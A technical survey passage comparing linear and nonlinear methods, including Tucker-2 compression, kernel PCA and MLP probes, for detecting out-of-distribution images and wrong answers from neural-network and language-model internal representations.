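The directions that dominate a layer's weights may repeat what the classifier already uses to choose its label, in which case they would add little information beyond its confidence. The same kind of projection may work better for detecting unfamiliar images. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives its subspace from the SVD of the final layer's weights and needs no training data. To detect a classifier's own mistakes, a designer still needs labelled errors, because the weights alone don't indicate whether to keep the directions with the largest or the smallest singular values.

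### Compressing layers and features together

All the methods so far treat the representation as one list of numbers per layer. A language model's answer produces such a list for every token at every layer, and errors may leave traces in several of them. Sharma and colleagues built a detector that compresses nine middle layers at once, and tested it on the models' own answers:

1. For each layer and each coordinate, compute the maximum over all the tokens in the answer, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same two percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. This gives three tables, with layers as rows and coordinates as columns, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the answer.
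2. For each kind of table X, find up to five directions across layers, U_L, and 64 directions across coordinates, U_F, that retain as much of the variation as possible. This step, a Tucker-2 decomposition, uses no labels.
3. Replace each table with the small table U_LᵀXU_F. The three small tables contain 896 numbers in total.
4. Train a random forest, which averages the votes of 200 decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is wrong.

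Each of the 896 numbers is a weighted sum of the entries in a table, but the weight of each entry must be the product of a weight for its layer and a weight for its coordinate. In the Qwen model, this restriction reduces the number of weights to estimate to 1.15 million, compared with 45.6 million for ordinary PCA with the same output size.

The next table gives AUROCs with no question shared between training and test. All rows except HARP use the random forest.

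| Projection | Numbers kept | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker-2 | 896 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.825 |
| Tucker-2, one layer direction | 192 | 0.880 | 0.874 | 0.891 | 0.813 |
| Tucker-2, eight coordinate directions | 112 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.811 |
| PCA | 896 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.820 |
| Random directions | 896 | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.772 |
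| HARP | 256 per token | 0.775 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.750 |

Results varied by one or two hundredths between random splits of the data, so the small differences between Tucker-2 and PCA mean little. The number of directions hardly matters, since keeping 112 numbers works almost as well as keeping 896. Random directions beat HARP's in all four columns. HARP uses only the last layer and a different classifier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the directions, but it suggests that the choice of layers and summaries can matter more than the choice of subspace.

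Tucker-2 has a clearer advantage over PCA in some settings when labelled questions are scarce. With a tenth of the training questions, it scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than PCA in three of the four settings and slightly lower in the fourth. With a twentieth, it scored clearly higher in only one.

Replacing the random forest, a nonlinear map, with logistic regression lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. The AUROC rose slightly in the other two, which both used TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, because on TruthfulQA the logistic regression did better when it used only one of the three small tables.

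There may also be a signal that no weighted sum of these numbers can capture. For Qwen's answers on TyDiQA-GP, Sharma and colleagues found that the representations of wrong answers spread over more directions than those of correct answers. The 64 leading directions held about 65% of the variance among correct answers, but only 52% to 56% among wrong ones. An effective count of directions, which equals m when the variance is spread evenly over m of them, was about twice as high for wrong answers. It was still at least 1.5 times as high when every wrong answer was matched with a correct answer to the same question. But a wider spread does not by itself make errors easy to detect. The ratio between the two counts was highest at the model's input layer, where a single-layer detector reached an AUROC of only 0.765, compared with an average of 0.868 in the nine middle layers.

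## How do nonlinear maps work, and what have they gained on images?

Most research on nonlinear maps for image classifiers aims to detect unfamiliar images rather than wrong decisions. Kernel PCA, a well-documented example, applies a nonlinear map to the representations and then runs ordinary PCA on the result. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used it to raise the average AUROC on one network from 0.57 to 0.88. Almost nine-tenths of that gain came from scaling every representation to the same length. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detectors and found that kernel PCA was the best single choice for one family of networks but hardly ever the best for others. Simple scores computed from a classifier's output probabilities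 worked better for detecting its own mistakes.

### Reconstruction error and the ring

PCA can serve as a detector without any labelled errors or examples of unfamiliar images. The designer computes the mean μ of the training representations and their leading principal directions, and stores these directions as the columns of a matrix U. Dropping a new representation z onto the subspace that they span gives its reconstruction. The score is the distance between the two:

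e(z) = |(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)|

If the training images vary mostly within the subspace, their errors are small, and an image that varies in other ways should have a larger error. Although the subspace is linear, the score is a length, which involves squares, so it is not a linear projection.

Detection by PCA reconstruction error fails when the training data lie on a curve. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, the training images are spread evenly around a ring of radius 1, and an unfamiliar image is at the ring's centre. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA with one component keeps an arbitrary line through the centre. The reconstruction error is the distance from that line. It averages 0.64 for the training images but is 0 for the unfamiliar image, so the detector scores that image as perfectly familiar. Keeping both components doesn't help, because every point then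 has an error of 0.

The squared length of z would solve this problem, but a designer rarely knows the shape of the data in advance. Kernel PCA can adapt to many shapes.

### Kernel PCA step by step

A nonlinear map φ turns z into a longer vector φ(z), and kernel PCA fits a flat subspace to these longer vectors. In the original space, that subspace can correspond to a curved surface. The inner product of two mapped vectors is called the kernel, and it measures how similar the two original points are. The Gaussian kernel is

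k(z₁, z₂) = exp(−γ|z₁ − z₂|²)

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ.

The exact map for this kernel has infinitely many coordinates. Classic kernel PCA avoids computing them by working with a matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training images. For the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, this matrix would have 1.6 trillion entries and take up about 6.6 terabytes. Fang and colleagues instead approximate φ with M coordinates called random Fourier features:

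φᵢ(z) = √(2/M) cos(ωᵢᵀz + uᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is a random vector whose coordinates are normally distributed with variance 2γ, and uᵢ is a random angle. For two points, the product of their i-th features, averaged over the random angle, is cos(ωᵢᵀ(z₁ − z₂))/M. Averaging the cosine over ωᵢ gives the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ|z₁ − z₂|²). The inner product of the two points' feature vectors is the sum of M such products, so it approximates the kernel, more closely as M grows.

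The full method has four steps:

1. Divide every training representation by its length.
2. Draw the random vectors and angles once, and compute the M features of every training image.
3. Run PCA on these features and keep the leading directions.
4. Scale and map each new image in the same way, and use its reconstruction error in the mapped space as the score.

The ring example shows what the Gaussian kernel adds. The next table uses the kernel's exact map with γ = 1 and skips the scaling step because the centre has no direction.

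| Point | Error, PCA with one component | Error, kernel PCA with four components |
|---|---|---|
| Any point on the ring | 0 to 1 | 0.27 |
| Centre of the ring | 0 | 0.76 |
| A point 3 from the centre | 0 to 3 | 1.14 |

All training images now have the same small error, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects both the centre and the distant point.

In a smaller test with 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, where using the full matrix was feasible, the approximate explicit maps detected unfamiliar images better than the matrix version. This may be because the matrix version measured only the part of the error within the span of the mapped training images.

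### The choice of kernel

Fang and colleagues based their kernels on an existing nearest-neighbour detector. The detector scales all representations to length 1 and scores a new image by its distance to a nearby training image. It performs noticeably worse without the scaling, which is a nonlinear map. The inner product of two scaled vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the corresponding kernel is called the cosine kernel. The distance between scaled vectors was evidently useful, so Fang and colleagues then applied a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on distance.

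They compared several kernels on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from four collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The table gives averages over the four. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

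| Kernel | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear PCA) | 0.575 | 84% |
| Polynomial | 0.472 | 97% |
| Laplacian | 0.502 | 95% |
| Gaussian | 0.506 | 95% |
| Cosine | 0.839 | 58% |
| Cosine, then polynomial | 0.780 | 68% |
| Cosine, then Laplacian | 0.806 | 63% |
| Cosine, then Gaussian | 0.875 | 49% |

Without the scaling, every nonlinear kernel did worse than linear PCA, and the Gaussian kernel did no better than guessing. The Gaussian kernel works only if γ suits the typical distance between points. The method behaves like linear PCA if γ is very small, but if γ is very large, all mapped points are nearly perpendicular to one another and PCA finds no structure. Unscaled representations can lie far apart, which has the same effect as a large γ and probably contributed to the failure.

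Scaling helps because the reconstruction error equals the length of z − μ times the sine of the angle between z − μ and the subspace. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that this length is typically greater for familiar images, which raises their errors. For example, a familiar image at a distance of 10 from the mean with a sine of 0.1 has an error of 1, and so does an unfamiliar image at a distance of 2 with a sine of 0.5, even though its angle to the subspace is much larger. On SUN and Places, this effect pushed linear PCA below 0.5, to 0.449 and 0.452, so unfamiliar images tended to have smaller errors than familiar ones.

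*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, adds an explanation based on centring. PCA subtracts the mean representation of the training images from that of every new image, but the representations of unfamiliar images have different lengths and so a different mean. Scaling moves the two means closer together. A linear map often uses a difference in means as its signal, but reconstruction error is calculated without labels that could show whether short representations are suspicious, and here short representations get low errors, as if they were familiar. Scaling removes this misleading effect of length, together with any useful information in it.

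The follow-up also approximates the map in a second way, with the Nyström method. This method selects a few thousand training images as landmarks and describes each new image by its kernel values with them. Unlike random Fourier features, the landmarks depend on the data, so the designer can choose the most useful ones. Fang and colleagues pick the training images on which the classifier is least confident, because these probably lie near the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. They report better detection with less computation. They also explore learning the kernel's parameters from data, since the first version required careful manual tuning.

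### Accuracy and cost against other detectors

The next table gives AUROCs for the same ResNet-50. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs, and low values indicate an unfamiliar image.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.877 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.820 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.829 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
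| Nearest neighbours | 0.865 | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.971 | 0.850 |
| Linear PCA | 0.520 | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.878 | 0.575 |
| Kernel PCA, cosine | 0.834 | 0.799 | 0.738 | 0.983 | 0.839 |
| Kernel PCA, cosine-Gaussian | 0.893 | 0.837 | 0.789 | 0.981 | 0.875 |

Cosine-Gaussian kernel PCA has the highest average, but its lead over the energy score comes entirely from Textures. The energy score did better on each of the other three collections and takes almost no extra computation.

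The advantage over nearest neighbours is more consistent, and it is largest in memory and speed. The neighbour search stores the representations of all training images, which take about 20 gibibytes, and took 15.6 milliseconds per image. Cosine-Gaussian kernel PCA with 4,096 random features needed 29 mebibytes and took 0.086 milliseconds per image, about 180 times faster. It was also slightly more accurate on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.950 against 0.942. The cosine kernel alone reached only 0.912 there, so the Gaussian step mattered more than on ImageNet.

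Kernel PCA also works well combined with other scores. Fang and colleagues multiplied the energy score by one minus the reconstruction error, which raised the energy score's average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.862 to 0.926. Energy depends on the length of the representation, so it may supply the information that the scaling removes.

An earlier score by Xiaoyuan Guan and colleagues, which divides the linear reconstruction error by the length of z, reached 0.888 in the same combination. Apart from the centring, this is almost the same as using the cosine kernel. When each method was combined with a stronger score, an energy score computed after capping unusually large coordinates, the results were nearly equal, at 0.960 for cosine-Gaussian kernel PCA and 0.958 for Guan's score.

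### Does the gain carry over to other networks?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested their 22 detectors on two main kinds of network. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch on each task, using three different training methods. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them together, after it had been trained on a larger collection. Each network learned one of four sets of small photographs. They sorted the unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images, as measured by CLIP, a separate model of images and text. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, other photographs of objects were near, house numbers were in the middle group, and textures were far.

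Their main measure is the average risk of an undetected failure across all thresholds. Statistical tests then identify the detectors that are indistinguishable from the best one.

Kernel PCA did best on the fine-tuned transformers. In the middle group, it was among the top detectors for three of the four training sets. It was the best detector in 22% of all combinations of transformer and unfamiliar collection, more often than any other, and the best choice for a designer who had to use one detector throughout. But linear reconstruction error was among the top detectors in the near group, as was a simpler relative of linear PCA in the far group, the length of the part of z outside the main linear subspace.

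On VGG-13, kernel PCA was rarely in the top group. The energy score and the largest raw output did best on near images. On more distant images, the top methods included the cosine between z and the weights of the closest class, and the distance from z to the classifier's decision boundaries.

Kernel PCA did even worse on ImageNet. It was the best detector in only 0.3% of the 376 combinations of 47 pretrained networks and eight unfamiliar image collections. It was also the only detector whose results were unstable when the researchers changed the sample of images used to fit it. This test may understate kernel PCA's performance, because the researchers fitted all detectors to 100 images per class, whereas the 2024 study used the whole training set.

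The scaling step performed much better. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling all representations to length 1 was the best method in 34% of cases, more often than any other. The unscaled version was best in only 6%. Both distances are nonlinear, but neither needs random features or a choice of γ.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the differences between networks to "neural collapse", in which the representations of each class can gather tightly around the class mean late in training, and the means can line up with the weights of the last layer. On a measure of misalignment where 0 is perfect, the VGG-13 networks averaged 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformers 0.85 to 1.27. If a network has collapsed, the angle between a familiar image's representation and the nearest class's weights already describes the image well. A less collapsed representation retains more structure,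 which a subspace or a curved surface can capture.

This explanation fits the rankings, and similar detectors tended to do well on networks with similar geometry, but it isn't yet a reliable way to choose a detector. A model that learned from VGG-13 to predict good detectors from these measurements also worked on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. But its shortlists did worse than random ones of the same size on the transformers, and only slightly better than random on ImageNet.

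Another result suggests that nonlinear maps help partly because they can separate the classes. The researchers fitted a separate linear subspace to each class and measured an image's reconstruction error in the subspace of its predicted label. On VGG-13, this improved linear reconstruction error as a detector in all 32 comparisons, by an average of 38.6 points. For scale, the 22 detectors ranged from 176 to 226 in one typical test. It also helped in 26 of 32 comparisons on the transformers. The same change did not significantly improve kernel PCA on either kind of network, possibly because a curved surface can already follow the separate classes. Gorban and colleagues similarly use a separate linear corrector for each cluster.

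### When a nonlinear map raises the effective dimension

Kernel PCA uses no examples of errors. A designer who has a few examples can instead map all representations with φ and fit a linear discriminant there, as in the correctors based on the separation theorems. *Learning from Few Examples with Nonlinear Feature Maps* (Tyukin, Sutton and Gorban, 2022) relates the probability that this approach succeeds, under certain assumptions about the data, to the intrinsic dimension of the mapped data. A map can thus help by giving low-dimensional data a higher effective dimension.

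The ring can illustrate both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose correct decisions are spread evenly around the ring and one known error also lies on it. After centring, a single-error corrector with α = 0.8 rejects the cases within a certain angle of the error. With the Gaussian kernel, this angle shrinks as γ grows. The last column shows the dimension that Albergante and colleagues' formula gives, without whitening, for the share of correct decisions rejected.

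| Map | Angle on each side of the error | Correct decisions rejected | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37° | 20% | 2 |
| Gaussian, γ = 1 | 22° | 12% | 3 |
| Gaussian, γ = 100 | 2.7° | 1.5% | 6 |
| Gaussian, γ = 10,000 | 0.27° | 0.15% | 10 |

With γ = 10,000, points on a simple ring are as easy to separate as points spread evenly over a sphere in ten dimensions. The representation contains no more information than before, and the corrector has merely become more selective. Whether this helps depends on where new errors fall:

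- **Errors close to the known one.** If new errors are spread evenly within 2° of the known error, the map with γ = 100 catches all of them and rejects 1.5% of correct decisions. Without a map, the corrector also catches them all but rejects 20% of correct decisions.
- **Errors less tightly clustered than the map assumes.** With γ = 10,000, the corrector catches only about one in seven of the same errors, although the effective dimension is higher.
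- **Errors spread like correct decisions.** No map can separate the two, whatever its effective dimension.

A map can therefore separate known errors better while making the corrector worse at catching new ones. Choosing γ well requires enough labelled errors to show how tightly they cluster, and these are scarce in the few-shot setting. No γ can help with a pure mean shift, as in example (a), because the best map is already linear.

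### Unfamiliar images and wrong decisions

Fang and colleagues tested their 2024 method only on separating familiar from unfamiliar images, so their AUROCs don't measure how well it detects a classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. For example, suppose a classifier divides the ring into several classes and makes its mistakes near the boundaries between them. Kernel PCA gives every point on the ring the same reconstruction error, 0.27, so it can't distinguish those mistakes from correct decisions. The classifier's own probabilities could, if they are more evenly spread near the boundaries.

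Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the two tasks separately. To test detection of unfamiliar images, they compared these only with correctly classified familiar images, so a detector could not score better by flagging ordinary mistakes. To test error detection, they checked whether each detector could tell wrong labels from correct ones on familiar images. Scores based on the output probabilities did best at error detection, both on VGG-13 and on the transformers. The best scores included the largest probability, as in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, and GEN, a form of entropy that measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.

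Some of the best detectors for one task can be among the worst for the other. In a worked example, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked six detectors by how well they detected wrong labels on CIFAR-10 over 15 training runs. GEN had the best average rank, 1.7, and the largest probability came third with 3.1. The cosine with the class weights averaged 3.9, and the distance to the decision boundaries 4.6. The energy score, one of the best detectors of near unfamiliar images on VGG-13, came last with 5.5.

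These tests don't rule out a nonlinear error corrector for images, because kernel PCA and most of the other geometric scores never use the classifier's labelled mistakes. Heng and Soh's quadratic score uses them, and it helped when there were enough labels.

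## Do nonlinear maps catch more errors in language models?

Small neural networks have detected false statements no better than well-regularised linear probes when the model is given the answers to judge. Results are mixed for answers the model generates itself. In one large study, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) beat the best linear map by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, but in another, an MLP scored 0.56 and logistic regression scored 0.91.

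An MLP can compute anything a linear map can, because two of its units can reproduce any weighted sum s of its inputs exactly. One unit outputs s when s is positive and 0 otherwise, the other does the same for −s, and subtracting the second output from the first gives s. So if an MLP scores lower than a linear probe on the same representations and labels, the cause is the fitting, for example too few labels or too little regularisation.

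### Supplied answers

Lee and colleagues trained an MLP with 256 units on the same supplied answers and layers as their penalised logistic regression. To limit overfitting, they used dropout, which switches off a random 30% of the units at each training step. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, with 4,135 to 20,000 answers each, the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.002, and both averaged 0.952. An MLP of this size might miss a signal to which thousands of coordinates each contribute a little, like the difference in spread in example (b), but it would probably have found a strong nonlinear signal.

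Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports a similar result for three models with weights compressed to four bits each. The probes classified supplied answers and claims from four datasets of 400 items each, with 280 used for fitting and 80 for testing. The linear probe and an MLP with layers of 256 and 64 units scored within 0.01 of each other in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

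This evidence is weaker than it looks because both probes scored at least 0.997 in six of the twelve comparisons, which left almost no room for a difference. The scores also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.025, which is larger than any gap between the probes.

The MLP was clearly more accurate on one dataset, a synthetic set of simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols. It classified 98% to 99% of them correctly, compared with 91% to 96% for the linear probe. But the linear probe's AUROC was at least 0.998, so it ranked nearly all the statements correctly. Its lower accuracy came from a badly placed threshold, which a designer can fix without changing the map.

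### Misconceptions and question topics

Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, looked for students' errors rather than the model's own. They gave maths questions to six language models and used probes to identify the misconception behind each wrong answer option, such as rounding down instead of up. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines, for each misconception, the share of the probe's guesses that are right with the share of cases it finds. The scores are then averaged over all the misconceptions, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

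They tested each model twice, once with the wrong option visible and once with only the question. On the Eedi dataset, which had 565 wrong options and 23 misconceptions, an MLP with 128 units did worse than logistic regression in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024, and better in the other, by 0.012. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviation across test folds, which was as high as 0.09.

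On a second dataset, ConceptKT/MathQA, with 15,384 items, the MLP did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. The labels in this dataset are the questions' topics, such as simple interest or probability, not errors. Having more labels may have helped the MLP, but the 15,384 items come from only 3,846 questions, each contributing four wrong options with the same label. When the models read only the question, all four items have the same representation, so the probes had only 3,846 different examples.

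### The models' own answers

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a maths or programming problem. Logistic regression had a higher AUROC than an MLP in 11 of 15 comparisons, a lower one in three, and the same in one.

The MLP's worst result was 0.56 against the linear probe's 0.91, for a small programming model that solved only 14% of its problems. Its best was 0.76 against 0.64, for GPT-OSS-20B's maths answers at high reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leaves the signal in place but makes it harder to extract with a linear map. That is possible, but the model solved 92% of these problems, so there were few failures to learn from. At medium effort, the MLP was slightly worse than the linear probe. On another set of maths problems, the probes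 had to predict the share of attempts that would succeed. At high effort, the MLP's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the true shares, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports larger gains. The probes score each token of a longer text and flag invented names, dates and citations. Recall in the table is the share of invented tokens that a probe catches at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

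| Text | AUROC, linear | AUROC, MLP | Recall, linear | Recall, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The AUROCs may be unreliable, because for all eight probes they equal the reported accuracy to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. Recall improves greatly only on TriviaQA.

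The MLP may also have outperformed the linear probe because of how Liang and Wang trained it. They introduced the MLP with a four-part loss function that includes a focal loss, which gives extra weight to tokens the probe classifies poorly. Removing the focal loss lowered the MLP's AUROC by 0.37, about four times the largest gap between the MLP and the linear probe. If they trained the linear probe with a simpler loss, that difference could account for the whole gap. They also describe training the probes on Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the two LongFact sets, but a Llama model wrote the other two sets, so only the LongFact results clearly test the probes on a model's own answers.

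*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for nonlinear maps. The researchers had three small models answer each trivia question up to 32 times, appended "True" or "False" to every answer, and trained probes to recognise whether the appended word was right. The training sets had between 643,000 and 1.22 million examples.

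| Model | AUROC, best linear map | AUROC, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.711 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.632 | 0.732 |

The best linear map was the Fisher discriminant in all three cases. Its covariance matrix was well estimated, with at least 280 examples per coordinate, and shrinkage made practically no difference. Lee and colleagues attribute apparent nonlinearity to poor covariance estimates, but that explanation doesn't apply here. Using 32 of the 2,304 directions in Gemma's representation, the MLP scored 0.713, about the same as the best linear map using all of them.

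Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones have "True" appended, and the rest have "False", so a probe can't do well by judging an answer's length or style. But appending the word also creates a task that suits nonlinear maps. Suppose the representation contains a number c, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and a number t, which is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The appended word is right when c and t are equal.

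A linear probe computes ac + bt for some weights a and b. When the word is right, c and t are both 1 or both −1, so the score is a + b or −(a + b). When the word is wrong, they have opposite signs, so the score is a − b or −(a − b). Both pairs of scores are symmetric around 0, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. The product ct, a nonlinear map, separates the cases perfectly because it is 1 when the word is right and −1 when it is wrong. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the word with the answer and stored the result.

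The MLP may therefore do better because it makes this comparison itself. If so, it would not have the same advantage on an answer with no appended word. Testing both kinds of map on the answers alone, with the same number of labels, could settle this.

### Arithmetic errors and the circular probe

Arithmetic shows more clearly how the layout of a representation affects the choice of map. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers. The model gets about 1% of these sums wrong, and nearly all of its wrong answers have a wrong hundreds digit, so the probes only had to read that digit. They were applied to the representation at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. The researchers used 800 sums, about half of which the model got wrong, and kept 30% for testing.

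In late layers, the two leading principal components showed clusters of sums with the same hundreds digit, arranged roughly in a circle. A circle is a natural layout for digits, since counting up from 9 leads back to 0. But it defeats an ordinary linear regression, which tries to make one weighted sum equal to the digit. If the ten digits lie at equal distances around a perfect circle, the best linear regression gives these estimates:

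| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

A weighted sum measures only how far a point lies along one line. Digits on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 3, can have the same position along that line, in which case the regression can't distinguish them.

The circular probe reads the angle instead. It computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle into a digit:

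θ = atan2(w₁ᵀz, w₂ᵀz), digit = 10 × θ/360°

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and atan2 gives a point's angle from its two coordinates. An angle of 110° gives 3.06, which rounds to 3. The angle is not a weighted sum, so the probe is a nonlinear projection, but it has only 4,608 weights to fit, compared with over a million for the MLP in the same study.

In the last few layers, the circular probe and the MLP both read the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Linear regression failed at every layer, but ten-way logistic regression, which computes a separate weighted sum for each digit and picks the digit with the largest sum, also reached about 92%. On a perfect circle, the sum for the digit 3 can measure how far a point lies in the direction of 3, and no other digit lies as far in that direction. A linear probe can therefore read the digits if it uses ten weighted sums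 instead of one.

The same kinds of probe could also predict the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model's own answer was wrong in about half the cases. Sun and colleagues therefore detected errors by training one probe to predict the model's digit and another to predict the correct digit, and flagging a sum when the two predictions differed. They tried this with pairs of circular, logistic and MLP probes. They also trained a joint pair of circular probes and a single MLP to recognise errors directly. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

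None of the five detectors was a single weighted sum trained on right and wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how well a linear corrector would have done. It might have struggled even though both digits are linearly readable, because the model's digit can be too high or too low, and a weighted sum that rises with one kind of error falls with the other.

Accuracy on a balanced test also makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector is right for 95% of wrong sums and 95% of correct ones. Among 10,000 ordinary sums, of which 104 are wrong, it would catch 99 errors and raise 495 false alarms.

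Sun and colleagues also applied probes trained on plain sums to word problems that the model solved in ordinary sentences. The table shows each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Correct digit | Model's digit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5% | 3% |
| Circular | 49% | 66% |
| Ten-way logistic regression | 64% | 87% |
| MLP | 69% | 85% |

The circular probe was much less accurate than the other detectors here, perhaps because the digits no longer lay on a neat circle in the plane it had learned. The best error detector, the single MLP, was 72% accurate, and the pair of logistic probes was 68% accurate.

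Detecting an error didn't usually lead to a correction. On word problems with a fixed format for each calculation, a detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to try again, the model corrected only 11.8% of the wrong steps but left all the correct ones unchanged.

### Labels, penalties and the kind of answer

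The number of labels explains only part of the pattern. MLPs mostly did worse than linear maps on Eedi's 565 items, and clearly better with hundreds of thousands of examples. But Lee and colleagues fitted probes to 16,000 HaluEval answers and found no gain from the MLP, while 560 sums were enough to train an MLP to decode digits.

Regularisation can reverse the ranking. On the three instruction-tuned models, the stronger penalty moved Lee and colleagues' logistic regression from below both MLPs to above them, with every probe at the model's best layer:

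| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, weak penalty (C = 1) | 0.935 |
| MLP on 64 principal components | 0.938 |
| MLP on all coordinates | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty (C = 0.001) | 0.957 |

A researcher who tried only the weak penalty would conclude that the signal was partly nonlinear. Kavuri and colleagues used that penalty for all their linear probes, so it may also explain some of the MLP's gains on their larger dataset.

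MLPs depend on their training just as much. An older design, introduced by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in 2023, averaged 0.919 on the base models, while the newer MLP with dropout and the penalised logistic regression both averaged 0.952. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares probes on English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The MLP beat the linear probe in 10 of 18 comparisons, but never by more than 0.030. Its largest loss was 0.194, on Hinglish, where it scored 0.699 and the linear probe scored 0.893. A linear map with a high score existed in that case, so the MLP's training must have failed to produce an equally good map.

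Reducing a probe's capacity can help even when the probe is already linear. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) predicted errors on question collections that were not used to train the probe. Keeping 250 chosen coordinates out of 2,560 raised the AUROC on medical questions from 0.627 to 0.689. Keeping 250 random coordinates gave 0.677, so most of the gain came from having fewer weights to fit rather than from choosing the right coordinates.

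Lee and colleagues attribute Liang and Wang's results to the difference between supplied answers and free text. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because linear probes usually did better when Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted models' own failures. It might still matter indirectly. When a model processes a supplied answer, it may compare the answer with information it has stored, and the result could lie along a single direction. Just before the model generates its own answer, the representation may instead contain that answer and some evidence for a different one, as in the arithmetic study, but no direct signal that the two conflict. This would favour a nonlinear map, but the experiments so far don't separate this effect from differences in labels and training.

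### Does the architecture make features linear?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have to store many features in a linearly readable form because several of their parts read the representation through matrices, which can only compute weighted sums. These matrices include the unembedding matrix and those the attention mechanism uses to copy information between token positions.

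If part of a model computes a feature as the weighted sum wᵀz, changing z at right angles to w doesn't affect the result, so the information it uses must lie along w in every context. Saurez and colleagues call this the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem.

The theorem applies only to "communicable" features, which by definition requires that a weighted sum can recover them. It describes what follows if a feature is linearly readable, but doesn't prove that a particular feature, such as whether an answer is wrong, is linearly readable. Each transformer layer also contains a small MLP, which can combine several weighted sums nonlinearly, so a model can use information that no single weighted sum would recover.

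An experiment in the same paper supports the more modest claim that a nonlinear output layer, unlike a linear one, leaves a model free to store its answers in a form that linear probes can't read. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96, and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The network gave the right answer about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same representation was right only about 20% of the time. In some training runs the representations of the numbers formed a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded.

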